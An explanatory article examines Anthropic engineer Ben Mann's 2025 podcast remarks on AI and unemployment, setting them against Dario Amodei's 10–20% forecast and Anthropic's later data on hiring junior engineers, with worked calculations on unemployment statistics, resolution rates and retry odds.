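# Ben Mann's predictions about AI, jobs and unemployment

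## Ben Mann and the debate about AI and jobs in May and June 2025

Ben Mann is an engineer on the founding team of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. In two podcast interviews in June and July 2025, he described how he expected AI to change work. People have since widely credited him with predicting 20% unemployment, but that number comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the host, not Mann, brought it up in the July interview. Mann contributed a test, which he calls the economic Turing test, for judging when AI has become good enough to do much of the economy's paid work.

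Mann came to Anthropic from OpenAI, where he worked on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. He says in *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* (2025), a machine-made transcript of the July interview, that he was one of the first authors on the GPT-3 paper and handled the model's transfer to Microsoft's systems. He has been at Anthropic since its founding in January 2021. At the time of the July interview he was tech lead for product engineering, and he now co-leads Anthropic Labs, the company's experimental arm, with the Instagram co-founder Mike Krieger. Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026 describes him as "often referred to as a co-founder" but excludes him from the seven founders who control the majority vote, as Dina reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (2026).

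### What 20% unemployment would mean

The unemployment rate is the share of the labor force that has no job. The labor force is everyone who is working or actively looking for work. The U.S. figures come from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households, which the Census Bureau carries out for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. According to the Bureau's *The Employment Situation* (2026), anyone who did any paid work during the survey week counts as employed. People count as unemployed if they had no work that week, were available for a job, and had made a specific effort to find one in the previous four weeks. People on temporary layoff who expect to go back count as unemployed even if they are not looking. Receiving unemployment benefits does not affect how someone is counted.

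These rules matter for forecasts about AI because a machine can take over someone's job without adding anyone to the unemployment count. A translator who loses her job to software and starts delivering parcels counts as employed. If she gives up looking for work instead, she drops out of the labor force and isn't counted as unemployed either. Economists would call both cases displacement, meaning the loss of existing jobs because machines do the work, whether or not the workers later find other jobs. In October 2026, about 6.0 million Americans wanted a job but were not in the labor force, so they were not counted as unemployed.

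The latest monthly figures show the same effect on a small scale. In November 2026 employers cut 6,000 jobs, but the unemployment rate fell from 4.1% to 4.0%. The rate fell because the labor force shrank by about 178,000 people, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026).

A 20% unemployment rate would be far higher than anyone now working has experienced. In April 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy, the rate reached 14.8%, the highest since the modern monthly series began in 1948. Most of the unemployed that month were on temporary layoff, and the rate was back below 7% by December. Unemployment exceeded 20% only during the Great Depression. The usual estimate for 1933 is about 25%, which economists reconstructed later because the government had no monthly survey at the time.

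The labor force was 170.7 million in October 2026, and subtracting November's decline leaves about 170.5 million. In November, 6.9 million people were unemployed, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which takes its figures from the Bureau. At 20% unemployment, 34.1 million people would be out of work, roughly 27 million more than in November and about five times the November total. At 10%, the lower end of Amodei's range, the increase would be about 10 million.

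All of this assumes that people who lose their jobs keep looking for new ones. If 27 million people lost their jobs and half of them stopped searching, the official unemployment rate would be about 13%, because people who stop searching are not counted as unemployed or as part of the labor force. A forecast of job losses could therefore be right even if the unemployment rate forecast from it was too high.

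### Amodei's warning

In an interview published in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* on 28 May 2025, Amodei said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, in fields such as technology, finance, law and consulting. He said this could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030. He also described a future he thought very possible, in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year, and "20% of people don't have jobs".

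The two halves of the warning are quite different in size, though people tend to repeat them as if one followed from the other. Losing half of all entry-level office jobs would put an extra 10 million people out of work only if there were about 20 million such jobs to begin with. An extra 27 million would require about 54 million, a third of all the jobs in the country, and it is hard to describe that many jobs as "entry-level". The top of Amodei's range seems to require either that the losses spread well beyond junior staff or that the first wave of layoffs reduces spending and hiring elsewhere. Axios reported no calculation linking the figures.

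Amodei said he spoke out because the companies building AI have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". He thought that most workers were unaware of the risk and that AI companies and the government were "sugar-coating" it, and he hoped a public warning would get both to prepare. He acknowledged that it was odd for the head of an AI company to deliver this message, and that people usually replied that he was hyping his own product. One remedy he suggested, a "token tax", would cost Anthropic money by sending perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of an AI model to the government for redistribution. That proposal makes it harder to argue that his warning was only salesmanship, though it doesn't settle whether his forecast is sound.

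Much of the argument was about how firms would use AI. Anthropic's own research at the time showed people using AI models mainly for augmentation, meaning help with work they still did themselves. Amodei expected companies to move towards automation, where the AI does the job, in "as little as a couple of years or less". Axios wrote that firms might first stop opening new positions, then stop replacing people who leave, and only then replace existing workers with AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). If this is right, young people looking for a first job would be hurt first, and layoffs would come later. Aneesh Raman, LinkedIn's chief economic opportunity officer, made a similar point that month about junior programmers, paralegals and first-year lawyers.

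The evidence that the process had already begun was thin. Axios pointed to job cuts at Microsoft (6,000), Walmart (1,500 corporate jobs) and the security company CrowdStrike (500), a total of 8,000. The article includes a company statement mentioning AI only for CrowdStrike.

Other people in the industry were less gloomy. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had argued the previous September that a lamplighter who could see the present day would be amazed at its prosperity. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia agreed that AI would affect every job, but thought workers were more likely to lose out to a colleague who used AI than to the AI itself. Neither argument really answers Amodei, whose claim was about the next five years. An economy can grow much richer over a generation while many people have a miserable decade along the way. Nolan reported in *Anthropic researchers predict a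 ‘pretty terrible decade’ for humans* (2025) that the Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken predicted something close to that, with Douglas expecting the number of white-collar workers to drop within two to five years even if AI progress stalled.

### The economic Turing test

Mann entered this debate on 12 June 2025, two weeks after Amodei's interview, as a guest on No Priors, a technology podcast hosted by Sarah Guo and Elad Gil. The episode, *Will we have Superintelligence by 2028?*, covered economic Turing tests among other topics. He returned to the idea in July on Lenny's Podcast and explained it step by step.

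The name refers to a test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Mann's version replaces the judge with an employer, who takes on an agent for a particular job on a trial of one or three months. If the employer decides to hire the agent, and it turns out to be a machine, the machine has passed the test for that job. A trial of this length is much more demanding than a conversation, because the machine has to keep track of the work for weeks, recover from its own mistakes and be useful enough to keep.

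In Lenny's Newsletter's *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars, 20% unemployment*, Mann said of the phrase, "I didn't come up with this, but I really like it." He did not say who did. Some press coverage has still credited him with coining it, and the interview's show notes call it "Ben's" test.

Mann extended the test from one job to the whole economy by borrowing a method from the measurement of inflation. Just as statisticians track the price of a fixed basket of goods, one could track a basket of jobs. Mann would say that we have transformative AI once machines can pass the test for about 50% of "money-weighted" jobs, though he said the exact threshold doesn't matter much. He prefers the term "transformative AI" to "artificial general intelligence", which he finds loaded.

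"Money-weighted" means that each occupation counts in proportion to the total pay of the people in it:

score = (total pay in the occupations where a machine passes) ÷ (total pay in the whole basket)

The following basket is invented, and describes a small town with 710 workers.

| Occupation | Workers | Average pay | Total pay | Share of all pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 120 | $150,000 | $18.0 million | 36% |
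| Lawyers | 40 | $175,000 | $7.0 million | 14% |
| Customer-service agents | 200 | $40,000 | $8.0 million | 16% |
| Nurses | 100 | $85,000 | $8.5 million | 17% |
| Cooks | 250 | $34,000 | $8.5 million | 17% |
| Total | 710 | | $50.0 million | 100% |

If machines pass only for software developers, the score is 36%, which is below the threshold. If they also pass for customer-service agents, it rises to 52%, and the town has reached transformative AI in Mann's sense. If they pass for customer-service agents and cooks but not software developers, the score is only 33%, even though these two occupations make up 63% of the town's workers, because the jobs are poorly paid. Weighting by pay makes sense for estimating how much of the economy's output machines could produce, but it is less helpful for estimating how many people are at risk.

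Mann said that he mostly defers to expert forecasters on timing, and he put the chance of "some kind of superintelligence" by around 2028 at 50%. When the host asked what he meant by that, he pointed back to the economic Turing test and to machines passing it for enough jobs. The show notes give a firmer forecast than the interview, describing artificial general intelligence, which the test is meant to detect, as "likely coming by 2027-2028". Mann said another sign to watch for would be world GDP growth of more than 10% a year, compared with about 3% at the time.

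These two signs measure different things. Output can grow by 10% a year only if businesses are using the machines, but a machine could pass a trial hire in every occupation in the basket before any firm had changed its staffing. Mann said he liked the term transformative AI because it concerns whether AI is transforming the economy, but the test he chose for it measures what AI can do. He expected "massive effects" on growth and on how many people have jobs once AI passed the threshold, though he thought they would take time because institutions are "sticky".

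The invented town shows that the score is only loosely connected to unemployment. At a score of 52%, machines can do the work of 320 people. If employers keep all of them and get more done, nobody is out of work. If employers let half of them go, and half of those find other jobs, 80 people are unemployed, or about 11% of the town. If all 320 lose their jobs and keep looking without success, the rate is 45%. The score is the same in each case, but the outcome depends on the price of the machines, the demand for extra software and customer service, the law (which may well require a human lawyer), and whether other work is available.

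Jobs can also disappear without any machine passing the test. Software might do 30% of the work in each of the five occupations but be unable to do any of the jobs by itself. No employer would hire it after a trial, so the score would be zero. But if the amount of work in the town stayed the same, employers could get it done with 213 fewer people.

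## What Mann said in July 2025 about unemployment and which jobs go first

About twelve minutes into the interview of 20 July 2025, the host, Lenny Rachitsky, told Mann that Amodei had recently talked about AI taking half of white-collar jobs and about unemployment that "might go up to something like 20%", and asked what people were missing. Amodei's actual prediction was milder, at half of *entry-level* white-collar jobs and unemployment of 10–20%. Mann neither repeated nor disputed the 20% figure. He began by saying that there are different kinds of unemployment, and he gave no rate of his own in this part of the interview.

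The publicity for the episode went much further. Lenny's Newsletter listed "Why he believes 20% unemployment is inevitable" among the topics. The preview at the start of the episode probably added to the confusion. In the machine-made transcript, *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann*, the preview goes directly from Rachitsky's line about 20% to Mann's remark that capitalism may look completely different in 20 years, omitting Mann's discussion of unemployment in between. Anyone who heard only the preview could easily think that Mann had accepted the number.

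Mann expects AI to cause unemployment, and he predicted "a lot of displacement" in some jobs. He did not predict 20%, and his remarks don't show that he thought any particular rate was inevitable. He called displacement something that society needs "to get ahead of and work on", which suggests he thought people could still affect the outcome. He said nothing about Amodei's number. He may have agreed with it, or he may not have wanted to correct his chief executive on a podcast.

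### Two kinds of unemployment and a "scary transition period"

Mann distinguished between workers who lack the skills the economy needs and jobs that disappear altogether, and he expected a combination of the two. Economists usually call the skills problem structural unemployment, where there are vacancies but the people looking for work can't fill them. Retraining can help with that, but it does much less for people whose jobs have disappeared if employers have no other work to offer.

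The customer-service software company Intercom is a small example of how the two can mix. When it rebuilt its support team around AI, it created two new roles. It made its existing help-center manager the "knowledge manager", who prepares the material the AI draws on, and hired a "conversation designer" from outside, according to a case study by Fin, which is named after Intercom's AI agent. A support worker who lost a job in a similar reorganization elsewhere might see an opening for a conversation designer and have no chance of getting it.

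Mann left out the unemployment that comes from weak spending, as in a recession, although Amodei's 20% may depend on it.

Rachitsky then asked why most people had not noticed any of this. Mann answered that people are bad at thinking about exponential growth, which looks flat at first and then shoots up. He said he started to feel it in about 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, while many others noticed only with ChatGPT. If machines could do 1% of jobs today and that share doubled every year, it would be 4% after two years, which is easy to ignore, and 64% after six.

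This explains how large job losses could be coming without many people noticing, but it isn't evidence that they are. Early on, a curve that is about to shoot up can look much like one that will stay flat. Mann spoke of hitting "the knee of the curve", but an exponential curve has no knee. Where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the graph, so the bend can't be used to predict a date. Mann was also describing progress in AI, and employment need not follow the same curve.

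He was much more hopeful about the long run. If Anthropic and others "do our jobs right", he expected that in 20 years there would be safe superintelligence, labor would be almost free, and anyone could ask an expert to do anything. He borrowed the phrase "a country of geniuses" in a data center from Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He found it hard to imagine capitalism looking anything like it does today. He thought losing jobs might not be so frightening in a world of abundance, but he worried about the "scary transition period" before then.

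The unemployment rate would be of little use in such a world, because it could be close to zero while hardly anyone had a job or wanted one. Mann did not explain in this passage how people would get an income when their labor is worth almost nothing, which is the more important question. He also said it is hard to forecast what lies beyond the "singularity", his word for the point at which change becomes too fast to predict. His picture of abundance is therefore better read as a hope that depends on AI safety work than as a forecast.

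### Customer service and software

Mann named two areas where he thought change was already happening quickly. In customer service, he said, Intercom's AI agent Fin was resolving 82% of requests without a human. In software, he said, Claude was writing 95% of the code. He used both as examples of people getting more done, and did not say that customer service workers or programmers would be the first to lose their jobs.

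Mann's 82% probably describes one of the best deployments of Fin, since it was well above what most companies were getting. Fortune (2024) reported that the average was 51% in October 2024, after Intercom had switched the agent from OpenAI's models to Claude. Intercom's *What's new with Fin 3* gave an average of 66% a year later, so in July 2025 it was presumably somewhere in between. In 2026 Intercom gave an average of 67% across more than 7,000 teams. Some customers did much better, and Anthropic's case study *Intercom provides customer service tech that delivers up to 86% resolution rates* gives 86% as the top result. Intercom's own support team was also ahead of the average, and the company titled a podcast episode of 4 July 2025 *The Secret to Sustaining 75%+ AI Resolution Rates*.

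Intercom counts a request as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer was satisfactory or leaves without asking for more help. Some of the customers who leave will have been satisfied and others will have given up. The company calculates the resolution rate only over conversations in which Fin took part, and uses the term "automation rate" for the share of all conversations that Fin resolves. Sher's *Update to Fin performance metrics* gives the example of a business with 1,000 conversations, of which Fin had a chance to answer 500 and resolved 250. Its resolution rate is 50% and its automation rate is 25%. If Mann's 82% was a resolution rate in this sense, and Fin took part in 60% of conversations, it would have automated about 49% of all conversations.

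Mann had reasons to favor Intercom. Fin sponsored the episode, Mann called Intercom "a great partner of ours", and Intercom pays Anthropic to use Claude. Anthropic also uses Fin for its own customers, according to Intercom's *Why Anthropic chose Fin to transform their customer support*. These ties don't make the number false, but they help explain why he chose a flattering one.

The software figure has a different problem because transcribers disagree about what Mann said. In *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann*, a machine-made transcript, the sentence begins "with Claude", as if he meant all of Anthropic's code. In *Anthropic co-founder*, a page of personal notes with quotations from the interview, it begins "Our Claude Code team". Claude Code is Anthropic's AI coding agent, which can change whole programs. The narrower version, about the Claude Code team, is very likely right. The transcript seems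 to drop the word "Code" elsewhere too, since it has Anthropic's lawyers "using Claude itself" where the notes have "using Claude Code itself".

Other figures from the company fit the narrower version. In Latent Space's *Claude Code*, a podcast interview from May 2025, Boris Cherny, the engineer who leads the product, estimated that Claude had written 80–90% of Claude Code's code. His colleague Cat Wu added that people still reviewed a lot of it. In January 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson put the share at 70–90% for the whole company and about 90% for Claude Code, according to *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026). A company-wide share of 95% six months earlier would be hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's figures.

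Mann preferred to put the point as "we write 10x more code or 20x more code". The two claims match if engineers type as much code by hand as they did before. Total output is then 20 times what it was if their own typing makes up 5% of it, or 10 times if it makes up 10%. But engineers who work with Claude usually type less. If they type half as much as before and Claude writes 95% of the code, total output is only 10 times what it was. The calculation gives no meaningful figure for Cherny, who had stopped writing code by hand altogether by January 2026.

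Later estimates differ depending on what they count. Cherny said in 2026 that output per engineer at Anthropic had risen by 200%, to three times the earlier level (Chiang, *The Man Who Built Claude Code Was Changed By It*). In June, Fortune (2026) reported that the amount of code written at the company had grown eightfold since the start of the year. That company total also depends on the number of engineers, and more code doesn't always mean more useful software.

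### Headroom and the larger pie

Mann expected "a massive expansion of the pie" in the near term. He argued that when Fin handles the easy requests, human staff can investigate the difficult ones they would have had to drop five years earlier. He added that he had never met a hiring manager at a growth company who did not want more people. That is probably true, but growth companies are the employers most likely to want more staff, and a payroll manager at an insurer whose business is flat might not.

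He then made an exception for lower-skill jobs and for jobs with "less headroom on how good they can be". Headroom is how much more or better work could usefully be done in a job. Someone who copies invoice details into a database has very little, because a correct entry can't be improved and the number of invoices depends on how much the company buys. Earlier in the interview, Mann said AI had already reached 100% on a similar task, extracting information from a simple form. A software team usually has plenty of headroom, because it has a long list of things it would build if it had time.

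Whether the number of requests grows enough to protect jobs depends partly on the share that AI resolves. If AI resolves a share *a* of requests, people handle the remaining 1 − *a*. If each remaining request takes as long as the average request did before, the total number of requests must grow by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *a*) to keep the same staff busy. At 82%, that is about 5.6 times. The table applies the formula to several rates, treating each as a share of all requests. The 95% rate is a target set by Fin's own support team.

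| Share of requests AI settles | Growth in requests needed to keep the same staff | Growth needed if each remaining request takes twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| 51% (Fin's average in 2024) | 2.0 times | 1.0 times |
| 67% (Fin's average in 2026) | 3.0 times | 1.5 times |
| 82% (Mann's figure) | 5.6 times | 2.8 times |
| 95% (the support team's target) | 20 times | 10 times |

The time per request matters because AI tends to take the easy ones. Suppose a team gets 100 requests a day, of which 82 take 5 minutes and 18 take 30 minutes, for a total of 950 minutes. If AI handles all 82 easy requests, it removes 410 minutes, or 43% of the work. Requests then have to grow by a factor of only about 1.8 to keep everyone busy. If the team had also been ignoring ten difficult requests a day and now answers them, it has 840 minutes of work, just 12% less than before. Mann's argument is therefore much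 stronger than the 82% makes it look, provided there is a backlog of difficult work.

Intercom's own support team had such a backlog. In 2022 a first response often took more than 24 hours, and most customers could get help only in business hours. Intercom's *Transformation in action* reports that by 2026 Fin was resolving over 81% of the team's support volume and demand had more than quadrupled. With four times the demand and 19% of requests left for people, the team would need 24% fewer hours if the time per request had not changed. But the remaining cases had become harder. If each took about a third longer than the old average, the team would have as much work as before.

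The larger pie is plausible at this company, but the effect on workers was still considerable. Intercom estimates that without Fin it would have needed at least 100 more support staff. Nobody lost an existing job because of that decision not to hire, and Fin's later case study reports that more than 40 people moved from support to other roles within a year. The people who lost out were those outside the company who would have applied for the 100 jobs. Intercom also sells Fin and set out to be the product's best advertisement, and few businesses can expect demand to quadruple. At a company with flat demand and no backlog, 81% automation could remove most of the support work.

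For programmers the simple version is harsher. If each one produces ten times as much, customers must want ten times as much software to keep the same number employed. Whether they do depends on how strongly demand responds to price, which economists measure as an elasticity: the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose that the price falls in line with the labor needed, and that elasticity stays constant:

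employment compared with before = (growth in output per worker)^(elasticity − 1)

If each worker produces ten times as much and the elasticity is 1, employment stays the same. At 0.5, customers buy about three times as much software and employment falls by 68%. At 1.5, they buy about 32 times as much and employment triples. Mann's optimism about software depends on the elasticity being above 1. It could be, because cheap software makes many small projects worthwhile, but he gave no evidence beyond the hiring managers.

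Ten times as much code also means less than ten times as much output, because programmers spend time deciding what to build, talking to colleagues and checking what the AI has written. If coding took up 30% of their time and became ten times faster, the whole job would take 73% as long as before, and demand would have to grow by only 37% to keep them all employed. As AI takes over the rest of the job, the required growth rises towards tenfold.

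### How Mann's view compared with Amodei's

Mann and Amodei work for the same company and made their forecasts within two months of each other, but the forecasts differed more than the headlines suggested.

| | Amodei, May 2025 | Mann, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 10–20% | No figure |
| Date | Within one to five years | None for unemployment; even odds of superintelligence by about 2028 |
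| Jobs hit first | Entry-level white-collar jobs | Lower-skill jobs and jobs with little headroom |
| Near term | Companies stop hiring, then replace staff | More work gets done, with a lot of displacement in some jobs |
| Long run | Great benefits, but a risk that wealth and power become concentrated | Abundance, with labor almost free |

Amodei's forecast is much easier to check because it has a number and a deadline. Mann's "immediate term" could mean six months or five years, and he did not say how many jobs have little headroom, so his forecast fits either a small or a very large rise in unemployment.

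Mann and Amodei agreed about how much good AI could do in the long run, but Amodei was more worried about politics. He told Axios that it could become hard for "a substantial part of the population to really contribute". He thinks democracy depends on ordinary people having leverage because they create economic value, and that almost free labor would take much of that leverage away. Mann described the same loss of economic value mainly as a benefit, since everyone could have expert help.

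The biggest difference is over which workers are hurt first. A first-year lawyer has an entry-level white-collar job, but it takes years of education, so Mann's "lower-skill" label doesn't fit. Someone who has answered phones in a call center for 20 years may have a lower-skill job in Mann's sense, but it isn't entry-level. Cooking and cleaning are also often called lower-skill, yet a chatbot can't do them. Mann thought robots might change that, and said humanoid models costing about $20,000 lacked only the intelligence to be useful. But both of his examples of rapid change were desk jobs.

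A year earlier, Anthropic's chief of staff, Avital Balwit, had a different view of which jobs would go first. She expected AI to be good first at anything a remote worker can do, and Fortune (2024) listed copywriting, tax preparation, customer service, software development and contract law as the jobs she thought would go first. Some of these take far more training than others, but people can do all of them entirely on a computer.

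Mann and Amodei disagree much less if headroom is judged by task rather than by occupation. Law firms have traditionally given document review to junior lawyers, and there is a limit to how well anyone can review a fixed pile of documents. A first-year associate may therefore have almost no headroom, even if a senior partner has plenty. Mann's principle would then often apply to the same people as Amodei's warning, including junior paralegals, data-entry clerks and many customer-service agents.

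It works less well for software. Amodei included technology among the fields where entry-level jobs were at risk, whereas Mann used programming as his example of people doing much more. Both could be right if companies want more software but need only experienced engineers to direct the AI. Total employment could then grow while junior programmers struggled to find work. Both could also be right if the field expands for a few years before machines can do the whole job. Amodei will have been wrong about junior programmers if companies keep hiring them in large numbers through 2030. If those jobs disappear before then, Mann's hopeful account of software will have left out people starting their careers.

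## Mann's advice to workers, and what happened to hiring at Anthropic

Later in the July interview, Rachitsky asked what people could do to keep AI from replacing them. Mann said that he was "not immune to job replacement either" and that "at some point, it's coming for all of us". He then gave advice for the transition period, while people still have jobs and AI can do only part of the work.

Other Anthropic employees seem to expect much the same. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes Anthropic's survey of 1,334 employees, which the company compared with a poll of 10,980 US adults. The employees expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work in four years, while US workers expected 28%, according to *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿.

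### Ambitious requests and fresh starts

Mann told people to be ambitious with AI tools and willing to learn new ones. In *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann*, he said that people who use new tools "as if they were old tools" tend not to succeed. He gave the example of programmers, who already knew autocomplete, which suggests the next bit of code as they type, and chatbots that answer questions about a program. A programmer who uses Claude only for those things misses most of what it can do. Mann said the people who use it well ask for "the ambitious change" and, if it fails, start again from scratch and ask "three more times".

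He said people outside engineering were benefiting too. Anthropic's lawyers were using Claude to redline documents, or mark proposed changes in them. The finance team was using it to query customer and revenue data in BigQuery, Google's database service. They were working in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, and Mann said Anthropic would build them something easier. One of the company's lawyers, Mark Pike, went on to create Claude for Legal, according to Stanford Law School's *How Agentic AI Is Redefining the Role of the Product Counsel*.

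Some evidence suggests that people did start asking for more. Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and, by comparing the tasks with freelance job postings, estimated that the value of the typical task rose by about 25%. The models also improved during those months, so users may have been responding to better tools.

Practice also seems to help. People who have used Claude for longer succeed with it more often, and Built In's *AI Probably Won’t Take Your Job — But Someone Using it Might* reports that differences in model, language, country and type of use explain very little of the gap. That fits Mann's view that using AI well is a skill. But people who get poor results may give up, in which case long-term users would succeed more often even if nobody had learned anything.

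### Why retrying works

Rachitsky asked whether trying again meant rephrasing the request. Mann said you can "literally ask the exact same question", because the models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a working program one time and a broken one the next. He called this "the dumbest advice". When AI developers test their models, they measure this effect by reporting pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt, and pass@N, the share it solves at least once in N attempts.

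Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If Claude succeeds 30% of the time, a first attempt and three retries give 1 − 0.7^4, or about 76%.

| Chance of success per attempt | Two attempts | Four attempts | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 19% | 40% |
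| 30% | 51% | 76% | 97% |
| 60% | 84% | 97% | over 99% |
| 90% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Retrying helps most on tasks of medium difficulty. It helps little when the model nearly always succeeds, so this part of Mann's advice should matter less as models improve.

Attempts at the same task aren't fully independent, though. A model that lacks a fact it needs will usually fail every time. Suppose Claude succeeds 60% of the time on half of a user's tasks and never on the other half. Its average is still 30%, but the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds is now only 49%. After one failure, the task is more likely to be one Claude can't do, so the chance that the next attempt works drops to 17%. After four failures it is below 2%, and the user is better off trying something else. Mann's "smarter" version of the advice, to list what has already failed and ask the model for a different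 approach, helps here.

The user also has to recognize the right answer. In a pass@N test, developers can score every attempt against a known solution, but a lawyer marking up a new contract has no known solution to check against. Suppose, as before, that each attempt independently has a 30% chance of being right, and that the user accepts every right answer but also half of the wrong ones. Within four attempts, the user settles on a right answer 45% of the time and a wrong one 53% of the time. If the user instead rejects 90% of the wrong answers, those figures become 68% and 16%.

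Retrying is therefore worth much more to an experienced lawyer than to a beginner, who may stop at the first draft that looks fine. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, similarly said in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that whether Claude's research creates any real value depends on the user's expertise in evaluating it.

Relying on AI may also weaken that expertise. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, a month after Mann's interview. They were getting a lot more done and taking on work outside their specialties, but some worried about losing deeper technical skills and the ability to supervise the AI.

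### What happens when everyone follows the advice

Rachitsky summed up the advice with the popular saying that AI won't replace you any time soon, but someone very good at using it will. Huang had said much the same in May. Mann didn't quite agree. He thought it was more that "your team will just do dramatically more stuff", and added that Anthropic was "definitely not slowing down on hiring at all". He recalled a new employee asking during onboarding why the company had hired them if AI was going to replace everyone. Mann answered that the next couple of years were critical and that AI was not yet at the point of "complete replacement".

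The saying is about competition between workers. If 50 people apply for a job and only one is very good with Claude, she has an advantage, but it disappears if all 50 are, and there is still only one job. Mann was talking about the total amount of work, which can grow if the employer has a use for everything a faster team produces. His advice can help everyone at once only in jobs where employers could use much more work than they get now.

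Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring. This is a small group of Anthropic's own customers, and interviews inside companies can't show how people who never got a job there are doing. Still, the findings suggest that learning to use AI tools may help people who already have a job more than those looking for one.

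The advice stops working once AI can do a whole job. The employer no longer needs a worker to ask for the ambitious change, and a few lines of code can start three more attempts. Mann's hopes for his two daughters, then aged one and three, suggest he doesn't expect ordinary career preparation to matter by the time they grow up. He said that ten or 20 years ago he might have been lining up a top school and extracurricular activities. Now he just wants his elder daughter to be "happy and thoughtful and curious and kind", and he likes her Montessori school's focus on curiosity, creativity and self-led learning.

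### Hiring at Anthropic since the interview

Anthropic's study of its own workforce, published on 16 October 2026, can be used to check what Mann said about hiring. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) draws on employment records, logs of AI use, measures of output, staff surveys, calendars, interviewers' scorecards and interviews with 17 employees.

Mann was right about the company as a whole. Anthropic tripled in size in a year and kept hiring more technical staff, but a much smaller share of the new technical employees were beginners. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which quotes the study at length, shows that juniors fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9% by mid-2026. Their share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%.

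Because these are shares, they don't show that Anthropic has fewer junior engineers than before. The technical share of the whole staff fell from 61% to 56%. If the company grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people while all these changes happened, technical staff would have risen from 610 to 1,680, and junior technical staff from about 128 to 235. But the junior share of new technical hires fell to a third of what it was, so Anthropic would have to hire three times as many technical people to take on the same number of beginners.

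The change mostly came after Mann's interview. Core technical teams began talking about needing fewer juniors in January 2026, and by April the engineering and research teams were prioritizing junior positions less. In a survey that month, roughly one in three managers of machine-learning teams, and one in five in software engineering, said AI had led them to cut back on hiring. Mann's claim was probably accurate in July 2025, but within a year it no longer held for new graduates.

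Fast-growing companies often start to attract more experienced applicants, which could explain some of the drop. If that were the only cause, the junior share should have fallen in other departments too. But it hardly changed there, and juniors still made up 26% of non-technical hires, according to Park's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. Together with what the managers said, this makes AI the most likely main cause.

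Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave Reason a similar explanation. He said the company was hiring more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, exaggerates, since about one in eleven technical hires was still junior.

The interviewers' scorecards show the same preference. Hiring managers put more weight than before on autonomy and judgment, and less on technical expertise and the ability to carry out a plan. This is a problem for Mann's advice, because young people applying to Anthropic are probably better with Claude than almost any other group of beginners, yet their share of the jobs fell by two thirds. Anyone can learn in an afternoon to ask Claude again, but judgment usually comes from years of the sort of work Anthropic now gives to Claude. The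 software engineer Lorin Hochstein (2026) warned in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that if the whole industry stops hiring juniors, it will eventually run out of senior engineers.

People who already worked at Anthropic did much better. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that when a product design team began using AI to write short pieces of text for the company's website, its members moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Anthropic also gives employees stock and tracks which jobs are at risk. Wilmers and colleagues wrote that none of this helps beginners: "Employment protections for incumbents will not benefit those not hired to begin with."

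Outside researchers have questioned Anthropic's motives and the study's framing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian story. When the study came out, Anthropic was expected to go public as soon as November. Anthropic benefits if other companies believe that Claude can do a junior engineer's work, and it has not released the underlying data. It is also an unusual employer, with soaring revenue and staff who build the product they use. But young workers elsewhere have had trouble too. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI.

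### Six agent hours for every human hour

Mann's prediction that teams would "do dramatically more stuff" came true at Anthropic, at least by the company's own measures. Engineers were making 5.1 times as many commits (saved sets of code changes) per person as in December 2025. Sales staff closed more deals. The company also processed more contracts, which fits Mann's example of the legal team.

To separate the effect of AI from other changes, the researchers compared 192 engineers who had taken up AI agents with 74 who had not. They looked at how each engineer's output changed over time, relative to colleagues in the same month. Engineers added much more code after they took up agents, and Park reports that they deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than code written by hand. The researchers acknowledged that adoption wasn't random. An engineer may start using agents because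 a big coding project is about to begin, which would exaggerate the effect.

By August 2026, the agents that employees started themselves worked six hours for every hour a human worked. In the research department, the ratio was 19 to 1. These ratios are less dramatic than they sound, because the researchers added up the hours of agents running at the same time. An engineer who runs six agents for an hour adds six agent hours to the total, even if five produce nothing useful.

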